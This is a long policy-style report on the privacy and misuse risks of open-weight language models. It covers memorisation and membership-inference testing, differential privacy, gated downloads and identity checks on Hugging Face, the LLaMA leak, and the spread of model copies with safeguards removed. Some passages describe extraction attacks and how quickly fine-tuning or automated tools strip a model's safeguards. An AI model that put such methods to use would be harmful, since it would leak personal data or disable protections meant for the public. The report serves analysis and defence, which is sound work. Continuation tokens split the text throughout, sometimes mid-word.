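Evaluators have to compare personal details in a model's output with the training data, because a model can invent a plausible email address or guess one from clues. Given a person's name and employer, it might combine them in the usual format and produce the correct address without having memorised it. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) proposes a framework for distinguishing memorised details from those guessed from clues. Since most developers withhold their training data, outside auditors often can't make the comparison.

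The insurer also can't assume that these rates apply to claims records. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) covers email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and warns against extending its leak rates to health, financial or government-issued identity data. The insurer would learn more by testing its own fine-tuned model on its own records.

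### Telling whether a record was used

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A typical method scores how well the model predicts the record and treats a high enough score as evidence that the record was used. To evaluate the method, researchers need both records that the developer used and records that it didn't.

Many early studies compared records from the training data with unseen records that also differed in other ways. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, compared Wikipedia text from before 2017, which the models had seen, with text from after 2023, which they hadn't. A method could do well by recognising recent events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrated the problem by reliably separating the two groups without using the model at all. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues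 (2024), in *SoK*, used a classifier based only on which words a text contained, and found strong differences between the groups in all six datasets they tested.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test in *OLMo-Detect* using OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training data. They matched training texts and unused texts on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They also removed unused texts that overlapped too much with the training data. A classifier given only the words then did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50.

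The researchers tried 18 membership inference methods, and the best had an average AUROC of only 0.68, where 1 is perfect. Membership was easiest to detect for curated maths problems. Detection accuracy improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, but not much beyond that.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons for such weak results. Developers train on enormous datasets, often using each document only once, so a document may leave little trace. Texts outside the training data also share many phrases with texts in it, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The first reason would not apply to an insurer that fine-tunes a model with several passes over a few thousand claims, so its records might be easier to detect.

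Even when a method's AUROC is 0.68, an attacker may still be able to identify a few unusual records with near certainty. Most of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested used only the model's output probabilities, whereas someone with the weights can also examine its internals. The result is better evidence that current methods are unreliable than that attackers can't tell which records an open-weight model was trained on.

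### Deduplication, filtering and differential privacy

Models tend to memorise text that they see repeatedly, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. The drawback is that developers sometimes repeat good documents on purpose. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) report says that its training mixture could include a document up to seven times. Deduplication also doesn't protect someone whose phone number appears in many different documents.

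Filtering removes personal data before training. In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, recommends filters that search for typical patterns and, where feasible, replacing real data with synthetic data. A pattern filter can find an email address but will probably miss a sentence that identifies someone by their job and village.

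Google filtered some personal information out of its Gemma training data, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found none in the text the models had memorised. Without an unfiltered model for comparison, we can't tell how much of this was due to the filter. There is also little evidence on how much computing power privacy filtering takes or how much harmless text it removes. The closest evidence is from Casper and colleagues, who report that a filter for dangerous biological knowledge used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but removed many harmless documents.

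Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a formal guarantee. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are small, training with or without any one record gives nearly the same range of results, so the finished model can't reveal much about that record. To achieve this, the developer limits how far each example can change the weights at each step, then adds random noise.

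VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, has an ε of at most 2 and a negligible δ. Since e² is about 7.4, an attacker who starts 50% sure that a record was used can become at most about 88% sure. This limit still allows a substantial leak, but it applies to every attack, including those not yet invented. When Google tested about a million training passages, it detected no memorisation, either exact or approximate.

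VaultGemma's privacy protection came with much weaker performance. The model scored 11.24 on the trivia test TriviaQA, while the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B scored 39.75. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, VaultGemma scored 39.09 and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.04. The models also differ in other ways, so differential privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

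The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If the same sequence appears seven times, the worst-case ε rises from 2 to 14. Because e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, this guarantees almost nothing. The insurer could better protect claimants by applying differential privacy during fine-tuning and treating each claimant's whole file as one record, but this would not protect people whose data the base model had already memorised.

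### Testing before and after release

Because a publisher can't withdraw released weights, privacy tests are most valuable before release, when the developer can still filter the data and retrain.

A model that passes may still become less private, because attacks improve while the released weights stay the same. In the book study, extracting a passage at the 0.1% threshold would take about 1,000 attempts on average. Cooper and colleagues note that their later search method can often produce a nearly exact copy of such a passage on the first try.

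A developer should therefore test long prompts, near matches and repeated attempts, and allow some margin for better attacks. Auditing software such as *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes the test for repeated attempts. Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't say what level of risk is acceptable, but they point out that an extraction rate tolerable for common phrases may not be tolerable for personal data.

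Users can still stop using a model if tests after its release show that it reveals its training data. The insurer needs to repeat these tests whenever it fine-tunes on new records.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous information. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Assessments of both likelihoods must account for any means that people are reasonably likely to use.

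Both conditions must hold for *every* person in the training data, so a low average leak rate isn't enough. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". It says that authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use, and that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. Output filters don't help with the first condition, since someone with direct access to the model can bypass them.

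Open-weight publishers will probably struggle to meet this standard without something like differential privacy. Even then, the developer would have to show that the privacy guarantee is strong enough to protect people who appear in many records.

In July 2026 the EDPB published a broader draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which is open for comment until 30 October. According to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain*, data passes the draft's main test if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another record about the same person, or infer anything specific and meaningful from the data. Data that fails needs further assessment.

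The draft also allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, following a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. If authorities apply this to models, a model might be anonymous for the insurer but not for the developer, who has the training data and can check which outputs are real. The European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR in November 2025, but the EU Council's later text reportedly dropped it, according to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026).

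## How gated downloads and identity checks work

A publisher who worries that people will misuse a model can ask them to identify themselves before they download it. Most gates on model hubs only record what users claim about themselves, and often nobody checks whether the claims are true. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, somebody verifies the claims.

### From open download to verified institution

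Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, sorted access to AI models into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Gated downloads are a single level on that scale, but the conditions that publishers can attach to a download vary a lot:

| Condition | What the user does | What somebody else confirms |
|---|---|---|
| None | Downloads the files | Nothing |
| Licence | Clicks to accept the terms | Nothing |
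| Contact details | Shares a username and email address | At most, that the address works |
| Questionnaire | States a name, employer, country or purpose | Nothing |
| Manual approval | Waits for the publisher to read the request | Whatever the publisher chooses to check |
| Verified identity | Shows an identity document | That the document is genuine and belongs to the user |
| Verified institution and purpose | Names an institution and a project | That the user works there and the project exists |

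Only the last two conditions are KYC checks. Manual approval can amount to one if the publisher contacts the applicant's employer, but the publisher may just glance at the form.

By default, users of JumpStart, Amazon's service for running ready-made models on its cloud, need only accept a gated model's licence to use and fine-tune the model, according to Amazon's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*. Honest users can learn from the licence what the publisher forbids, but this gate won't stop anyone willing to accept the terms insincerely.

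A questionnaire can look stricter than it is. *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, the gate on an empty repository that demonstrates the feature on Hugging Face, states that applicants must have a valid certificate in research ethics. A publisher could display the same sentence but approve every request automatically, giving the model to people without the certificate.

### A request on Hugging Face

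Suppose the insurer's engineer wants a gated model. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the procedure:

1. She logs in to her account and opens the model's page in a browser. She can't make the request from a script.
2. The page shows the publisher's terms and any extra questions, such as her company, her country or what she wants the model for. She agrees to share her username and email address.
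3. By default, Hugging Face grants access immediately. If the publisher has chosen manual approval, the request waits in a queue until the publisher accepts or rejects it.
4. Once she has access, she can download the files in her browser. To download them with a script, she must supply an access token.

The publisher can export a list of everyone who has asked for access, with each person's username, profile name and email address, and the time and current status of their request. The publisher can also see the answers to any extra questions. The list doesn't show what each person downloaded.

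The publisher can withdraw her access at any time, without notice, even if Hugging Face granted it automatically. After that, she can't download the model again or get new versions, but the copy on the insurer's server still works.

Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so every colleague who wants the files is supposed to apply. But one approved person can supply a whole company. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, since June 2026 automated build jobs have been able to read the gated repositories a user has access to without a stored token. This removes a token that could be stolen. But if such a job copies the model to the insurer's servers, the publisher's list will show one engineer, however many people use the model.

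An organisation on a paid Hugging Face plan can also put several models behind a single gate. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a user approved for one model gets access to every other model in the collection, including any added later. People approved for an earlier model could therefore get access to a more dangerous one without a new review. The organisation can avoid this by gating its more capable models separately.

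Hugging Face offers an optional block on users in the European Union, based on IP address, for models whose licences forbid distribution there. This is the only documented check that doesn't rely on users' own statements. An IP address gives a connection's rough location but doesn't identify the user.

Publishers could already add a real identity check to this system, because Hugging Face lets them approve requests with their own software, based on checks they carry out elsewhere. When Meta first released Llama 2, it did something similar by making users apply on its own website. The main obstacle to KYC on the hub is therefore that publishers would have to want it and pay for it.

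### How common gates are

Longpre and colleagues studied Hugging Face downloads up to August 2025. Trained annotators recorded the access conditions of 2,875 popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. Gated models had a negligible share of downloads until the end of 2022. In 2025, 2.4% of downloads were of models that required users to accept conditions, and another 1.2% were of models that also required them to share information. Every gate on Hugging Face passes on the user's username and email address, so the second group probably consists of models that required more than that.

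Longpre and colleagues describe gating as rising, and both figures for 2025 were higher than the average for earlier years. But the share for models that only required users to accept conditions rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell in 2025, the last year of the data.

The combined figure of 3.6% is a share of downloads, not of models. Gates presumably put some users off, which would make gated models look rarer than they are, and downloads of ungated copies of gated models also count as ungated. Even allowing for both effects, the great majority of downloads probably involve no gate, and neither of the two conditions requires proof of identity.

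### Delays and refusals

Automatic approval is immediate, and manual approval usually seems to take a few days at most. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users to expect an answer on Llama 2 within one working day. Hugging Face's sample wording for a gate mentions two to three days. Some people wait longer, such as the user in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, whose requests for several Llama models had gone unanswered for "a while". Nobody seems to have published the typical waiting time or the share of requests that publishers refuse.

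Some evidence suggests that gates frustrate users. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) sorted users' discussions on Hugging Face by topic. In the access and licensing category, 85 discussions were about permission to use a model, compared with 47 about citation identifiers and five about licence terms. Most were requests for access. These counts don't include people who gave up without posting.

Rejection is a bigger problem than delay, because a rejected user cannot apply for that model again. Stanford's Shah Lab, which publishes gated medical models, asks applicants for details such as valid ethics training and rejects some applicants because of errors in their forms. In a forum thread, *Gated Models - Entering & Displaying Rejection Reason?*, the lab complained that the website gave it nowhere to enter a reason. When it supplied one through Hugging Face's API, the applicant still couldn't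 see it.

An applicant who is refused access may have to appeal in public. Meta rejected one request for SAM 3.1, a model that marks out objects in images, without giving a reason. The applicant then posted *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access* on the model's discussion page, giving their occupation, country and intended use. A later message linked to a public page about the project. A university researcher made a similar appeal in *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. Both applicants were apparently in China, but two posts are too few to show whether that affected Meta's decisions.

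According to more recent Hugging Face documentation, a publisher can now reset a decision, which cancels it and lets the user submit a new request. This would help someone who made a mistake on the form, but only if the publisher agrees. Nobody else reviews the decision, and a forum user in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* says that Hugging Face does not normally intervene in a publisher's choices.

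### What a bank's check would involve for a download

The term "know your customer" comes from finance, where banks check customers to make money laundering and other crimes harder. A full check has five parts, and most of them could be applied to model downloads:

| Step | What a bank does | The equivalent for a model download |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Asks for a name, address and date of birth, and asks a company who owns it | A gate already collects a username, an email address and any other details the publisher requests |
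| Verification | Compares those details with a passport, a company register or another reliable record | The publisher or hub could pay an identity service to do this |
| Sanctions screening | Looks for the customer on lists of people and organisations it may not serve | The same lists would work, but only with a verified name |
| Purpose and risk rating | Asks what the account is for, and examines riskier customers more closely | The publisher could ask about the project, confirm it with the applicant's institution, and demand more evidence for a more dangerous model |
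| Continuing monitoring | Compares transactions with the stated purpose, updates its records, and can freeze the account | The publisher can refuse further downloads, but can't see or stop the use of a file already downloaded |

Asking about purpose is much less useful without monitoring. If a customer tells a bank that an account is for a bakery, the bank expects regular payments for flour and wages. If it saw large transfers to a series of foreign companies instead, it could ask for an explanation or freeze the money. But if somebody tells a publisher that a model is for summarising insurance claims, the publisher will see nothing later that confirms or contradicts this.

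The company that hosts a model is in a position more like the bank's. It can also investigate abuse, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and what it learns from one case would help it recognise the next.

Cloud companies can partly substitute for this monitoring when a model is large, because few people own the hardware to run one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000. Many users would therefore rent machines from a cloud company, which has their account and payment details and could close their accounts. But watching what customers do with a model would take away much of the privacy that leads companies such as the insurer to run their own. Small models can run on a personal computer, without a cloud company.

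### Costs, and why a download needs a stricter check

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the cost of existing identity verification services at less than $2 per user, paid once, so checking 10,000 applicants would cost less than $20,000. Judging the applicants' purposes would take far more work. At ten minutes per application, reviewing all 10,000 would take an employee about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. A large company could afford this, but a volunteer who shares fine-tuned models probably could not.

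Whoever runs the check also has to protect the data it collects. Wybitul warns of surveillance and leaks when a company links real identities to what people ask a model. A download check would collect less, because the publisher never sees the questions, but a store of passport scans would still attract thieves. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good reason for a hub not to keep the scans itself. An outside identity service could keep the documents and tell the hub only whether the applicant passed.

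Wybitul proposes identity checks for hosted models, and comparing these with downloads shows why checks on downloads are harder to design. The company hosting a model would sort its answers by subject and risk. In biology, for example, anyone could ask about basic knowledge, but users would have to prove their identity to get gene-editing protocols and hold a biosafety certificate to ask about the surface proteins of viruses. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Nobody has tested the full scheme.

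A publisher of weights can't limit verification to 0.85% of what people do, because the file contains all of the model's capabilities and runs without the publisher's software. If a model's knowledge of viruses justifies asking for a biosafety certificate, the insurer's engineer needs one too, even though she only wants to summarise claims. The publisher could avoid this by releasing a version without the dangerous knowledge. Wybitul considers separate versions robust against attack but impractical for a company that might need dozens of them. A publisher that needs only two, one public and one restricted, might find this easier if it can reliably keep that knowledge out of the public version.

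### Access for verified researchers

Özcan and colleagues, who want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, propose verified-access programmes that would let only researchers with suitable credentials download certain models. Meta ran a similar scheme for the first LLaMA model in February 2023. The company decided case by case and accepted requests from academics and from people in government, civil society and industry research laboratories, so the main criterion was where an applicant worked. Brammer notes that the weights leaked online a week after Meta began taking requests.

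The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a commercial scheme that sets access by model size. Anyone can download the 5-billion-parameter version. Some organisations can get a licence to run the 10-billion and 27-billion versions themselves if they pass the developer's review of their deployment, security and policies. Other customers use a hosted service, with a waiting list for the largest version. The card presents this as matching access to capability, but other developers publish much larger models with no such review, so the scheme probably protects the developer's business more than it protects the public.

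In these schemes, the publisher sets and applies the criteria, and neither publisher is known to let refused applicants appeal to anyone else. This is a particular problem for researchers who want to check the publisher's claims. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count independent scrutiny among the main benefits of open weights, because outsiders can find discrepancies between what a developer says about a model and how it behaves. A publisher that approves each applicant can choose which outsiders get to look for them. An independent panel that heard appeals would reduce this problem, though somebody would have to fund it and give it the power to overrule publishers.

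### Tiered access to biological models

Checking downloaders is easier to justify for specialised biological models, because fewer people have a legitimate need for them and many of those people work at institutions that already supervise dangerous research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a three-tier system in which developers would publish the weights of some models openly, give others only to vetted researchers, and keep the rest on their own servers. Access would depend on whether an applicant has shown a need for the model's capabilities.

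Verifying users through their institutions is still mostly a proposal in AI biosecurity. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that other fields already do this, but that nobody has done it systematically for AI biosecurity. It proposes keeping some restrictions on information about the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, even for verified researchers. Developers can enforce these restrictions on a hosted model but not reliably on a downloaded one, because the user may be able to remove them by fine-tuning.

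*BioTIER* also lists reasons these checks are difficult. Researchers may share their credentials, and institutions differ in how well they supervise their staff. Confirming someone's identity also doesn't establish what they intend to do. A university can confirm that a virologist works there and that it has approved her project, but it can't know everything she will do with the file.

Someone also has to decide which institutions and certificates to accept. A short list of well-known universities would be easy to check, but it would exclude independent researchers and many scientists in countries whose institutions the publisher doesn't know. For hosted models, Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval to people who can't get the usual certificate. A download scheme could do the same, but each exception would mean judging someone the ordinary checks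 can't verify.

### Staged release

A developer can also use a staged release, giving a small group access first and extending access if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. Hugging Face says that publishers commonly use gates to share early research models before a wider release.

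Releasing weights can't be undone, so the safest first stage is a hosted service. A second stage might give the weights to approved researchers, who can fine-tune the model and examine its internals. From then on, the developer learns about problems only if the researchers report them.

The developer normally decides when to move to the next stage. An applicant who is not admitted to the first group can wait for the public release, but the developer may cancel that release, or hurry it because a competitor has published a similar model. Written criteria would make these decisions easier for outsiders to judge, especially if the developer published them before the first stage began.

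A first release stage without incidents is better evidence about a model's flaws than about misuse. Suppose one user in 10,000 would try to do serious harm with a model. There would be about a 90% chance that a random group of 1,000 users included no such person, and the chance would probably be even higher for a group of vetted researchers. The developer would learn more about the danger by testing the model after harmful fine-tuning than from the absence of incidents.

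## Whether identity checks on downloads reduce misuse

Publishers have rarely asked for proof of identity before a download, so most of the evidence on such checks comes from weaker checks and from hosted models. It suggests that a know-your-customer (KYC) check could keep a specialised model within a group of a few dozen people for a useful time, but probably wouldn't contain a general-purpose model that thousands of people download.

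The argument for these checks has four premises:

1. The publisher or hub can tell dangerous applicants from harmless ones.
2. The people it approves won't pass the files on.
3. A refused applicant can't get an equally capable model somewhere else.
4. The check deters or delays enough harm to justify its cost.

An identity check can fail to prevent misuse in several ways, and the effects compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check refuses 80% of dangerous applicants, that the model has a 60% chance of not leaking, and that 30% of the people refused can't find an equally capable model elsewhere. On average, the check would then keep a model that capable from only about 14% of dangerous applicants (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3).

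### Telling dangerous applicants apart

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing export controls, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered people inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer because, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Nationality should be much easier to establish than intent.

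This is weaker evidence against download checks than it may seem. Anthropic had almost no time to prepare, and by its own account hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. A publisher of weights, however, can make applicants wait while someone checks their documents.

It was evidently practical to choose a few known institutions but not to screen every user at once. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the government exempted "certain trusted partners" on 26 June and that Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Mythos remained available only to approved US institutions.

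A nationality check can correctly confirm every detail a customer gives and still admit a company it is meant to exclude. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to China's military, but current export rules do not stop their subsidiaries from buying AI services.

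OpenAI later suspended some users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected them of training a rival model on its model's answers. It could do that because it hosts the model. A publisher of weights who discovered the same thing could not revoke the copies those users had already downloaded.

Intent is harder to check than nationality or ownership, since no document records it. Some applicants will also use false or borrowed identities, and thieves may take over honest people's accounts. In another invented example, one applicant in 10,000 is dangerous, and the check refuses 90% of dangerous applicants and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 applicants, it would refuse nine dangerous people and about 1,000 harmless ones, and approve one dangerous person.

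Supporters of identity checks can argue that a check doesn't have to detect intent to be useful. It could turn away people on sanctions lists and those who can't name any institution, and it could deter some people who plan a crime and would rather not give their real name. This seems right for careless or impulsive users, but a well-funded group could probably recruit somebody with a genuine identity and a plausible project.

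### Whether approved users keep the files to themselves

In February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights of LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the files on the message board 4chan, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. People download a torrent in pieces from one another, so there is no single server to shut down.

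The link spread quickly. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* notes that somebody asked Meta to add it to its page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta did not deny the leak. It said some people had tried to get around the approval process, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. The leaker may have been an approved user or somebody who got around the process.

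Meta also sent copyright takedown requests. GitHub took at least one copy offline, and the head of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. These steps may have reduced casual copying, but they could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the outcome was "the worst place of all". Ordinary people still had no easy way to get the model legitimately, while any malicious person who looked for it could find it. Access restrictions that fail to prevent a leak can therefore be worse than none in one respect, because honest users still follow them.

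Even if each approved user is unlikely to leak the files, a leak becomes likely when enough people have them. If n approved users each leak the files independently with probability p, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives some values.

| Chance that each user leaks | 50 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
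| 1% | 39% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

To keep the risk of a leak below 5% with 1,000 users, each user's chance of ever leaking the files would have to be below about one in 19,500. Nobody knows the value of p. Estimating it from the LLaMA case would require knowing how many people Meta had approved, and a single leak would still give only a rough estimate.

The formula also assumes that leaks are independent of each other, which is unlikely. Suppose the 1,000 users work at 20 universities, each with one shared copy, and the files can leak only through a break-in at a university. If each university has a 0.1% chance of a break-in, the risk of a leak is about 2% rather than 63%. Other connections between users raise the risk. For example, if thousands of people online start asking for a copy of a famous model, every approved user is more likely to share it.

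The chance that any given user leaks the model will probably rise as a programme grows. A publisher with 50 applicants can phone their supervisors and give each person a marked copy, and each applicant knows they would be one of few suspects if the model leaked. With 10,000 applicants, the publisher is likely to approve people after a quick look at a form, and applicants risk much less by sharing the model.

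The risk of a leak also grows with time. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of leaking the files each year. A programme with 50 users would then last 20 years on average before its first leak, and one with 1,000 users would last one year. Freely available models are likely to become as dangerous as any current model well within 20 years, so a small programme doesn't need perfect security.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) argues that gating is unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models, because researchers share files and logins with colleagues and the publisher can't see them do it, but that a gate is still useful because it puts some barrier in the way of sharing. Özcan and colleagues go further and model their proposal for verified researchers on dbGaP and UK Biobank, two databases that release sensitive biomedical data to approved applicants. That precedent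 is more relevant to specialised models with a small research community than to a chatbot that millions of people want.

### Altered and repackaged copies

A gated model can also spread without anyone leaking the original, because people who pass the gate publish their own versions. Some of them remove the model's safeguards first. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had converted these into 8,164 smaller or more convenient copies, an average of 2.4 each.

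Meta gates downloads of its Llama models, yet Llama was the starting point for 52% of the altered models and copies that came from Western developers and had an identifiable parent, or roughly 30% of the whole collection. The people who altered these models may have accepted Meta's terms and given Meta their details, but anyone who downloads an altered version gets it from a different publisher, who may not ask for anything.

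These numbers are approximate. 10a Labs, an AI security company, used a language model to sort 17,727 search results and did not have people check its decisions. It counted repositories, so the same weights can appear several times, and it did not record which copies had their own gates. The counts show that a self-declared gate does not keep altered versions of a model off the same hub, but they don't measure how many people used those versions to avoid a gate.

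Download figures suggest that people often get models as repackaged copies rather than from the original developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. One repackaged Llama model was among the ten most popular models created in the year to August 2025, with 1.0% of that year's downloads. The study doesn't report whether that copy had a gate.

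Hugging Face could require every version of a gated model to have the same gate as the original. But it would need to know which model each version came from, and publishers can leave that information out. The rule also wouldn't apply to other websites. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. Of these, 43% mentioned Ollama, which has its own collection of models, and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face.

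Hubs have more influence over the people who repackage models. At least 1,055 accounts had published altered models, but three accounts had made 52% of the repackaged copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Removing such accounts would disrupt the supply more than pursuing individual authors, but it would also affect legitimate users. Another of the three had published more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as copies of models without safeguards.

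### Free substitutes

Refusing an applicant has little effect if they can download an equally good model without a check. The effect of gating an open-weight model therefore depends on how much better it is than the best ungated one. Most measurements instead compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which shows roughly how long a leading model could stay ahead if its developer restricted access to it.

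That period is short. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put it at less than a year and shrinking. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) put it at only several months for advanced models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached similar results for individual models, according to a summary in National Law Review. In May 2026 the Center judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, and in July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

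These estimates measure general ability, but a model that is ordinary in general could be unusually dangerous in one field. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The tests covered the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed to make a biological weapon. gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. An identity check on gpt-oss-120b alone would therefore have withheld very little from someone interested in that subject.

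This argument has several weaknesses. It applies to general-purpose models, but a specialised biological model may have no equivalent elsewhere. It can also justify every release in turn, since each publisher can point to the others. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but they warn that many small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. If the leading publishers adopted checks together, the free alternatives would fall further behind.

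The supply of substitutes may also shrink for other reasons. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke discusses proposed Chinese export controls on AI and concludes that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is showing that it could. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Dawn that China would not want models as capable as Mythos to be open either. If the strongest free models fell years behind, an identity check on a better one would withhold much more capability.

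### What a downloader can do after approval

A hosted service can make up for a weak identity check by refusing dangerous requests and watching for abuse. Users who download a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, so the protection depends on how hard they are to remove. In a Financial Times test in May 2026, removing a model's safeguards took less than ten minutes.

Altering models this way has also become easier for people without specialist knowledge. According to 10a Labs, software that automates the process appeared in late 2025. The number of new altered models on Hugging Face then rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month, and the number of accounts producing them grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. Most users don't need the software, because they can download a model somebody else has altered. Searching Hugging Face for one common label for such models returns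 more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

An earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that models of this kind complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests, and even when a model complies, its advice may be useless. It is also unclear how many people use these models to do harm. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub programs as plainly malicious, but again relied on a language model's judgement. The 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. That averages about seven each, so most of the programs probably have few users.

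A publisher shouldn't count on a model's refusals to back up an identity check. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising. Tse and colleagues describe it as one of the most durable defences, because a user can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. The model can still use dangerous information that somebody types in or lets it look up. If the public version were filtered, the publisher would need identity checks only for the unfiltered version, which would be less likely to leak because fewer people would have it.

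### Evidence on deterrence

The LLaMA leak shows that approval by affiliation can fail quickly for a model that many people want. Meta assessed applicants individually, and the weights still reached the public within about a week. This single case can't show how often smaller or stricter programmes fail.

The altered Llama models are also evidence that a gate failed, but it was a weaker gate, because Meta did not ask Llama users to prove who they were. The counts don't rule out the possibility that a real identity check would have discouraged some of the people who altered the models, particularly if they faced a penalty for publishing the results.

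There is little evidence on whether identity checks deter misuse. Someone who gives up when asked for a passport leaves no record of what they would have done with the model. Özcan and colleagues warn that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence that open models are safe. Likewise, the lack of a known leak from a gated model is not evidence that its gate works, because the files may have leaked privately or nobody dangerous may have wanted them.

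Researchers could learn more from existing data by comparing how soon altered versions of gated and ungated models appear, and how many, among models of similar size, age and popularity. Publishers could report how many applicants abandon their applications and how many they refuse. These figures would not measure harm directly, but a check that made no difference to the spread of altered versions would be hard to defend.

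### Delay, accountability and warnings

An identity check that can't contain a model permanently may still delay its spread, which is useful if somebody uses the time. Z.ai delayed full access to GLM-5.3 by releasing it in stages because the model could be misused. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai helped to write, selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

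During such a period, defenders can use a model to find and fix software flaws before attackers have it. For most of that time, however, the protection comes from keeping the weights on the developer's servers. LLaMA's gated release, which gave approved users the weights immediately, delayed wider access by about a week.

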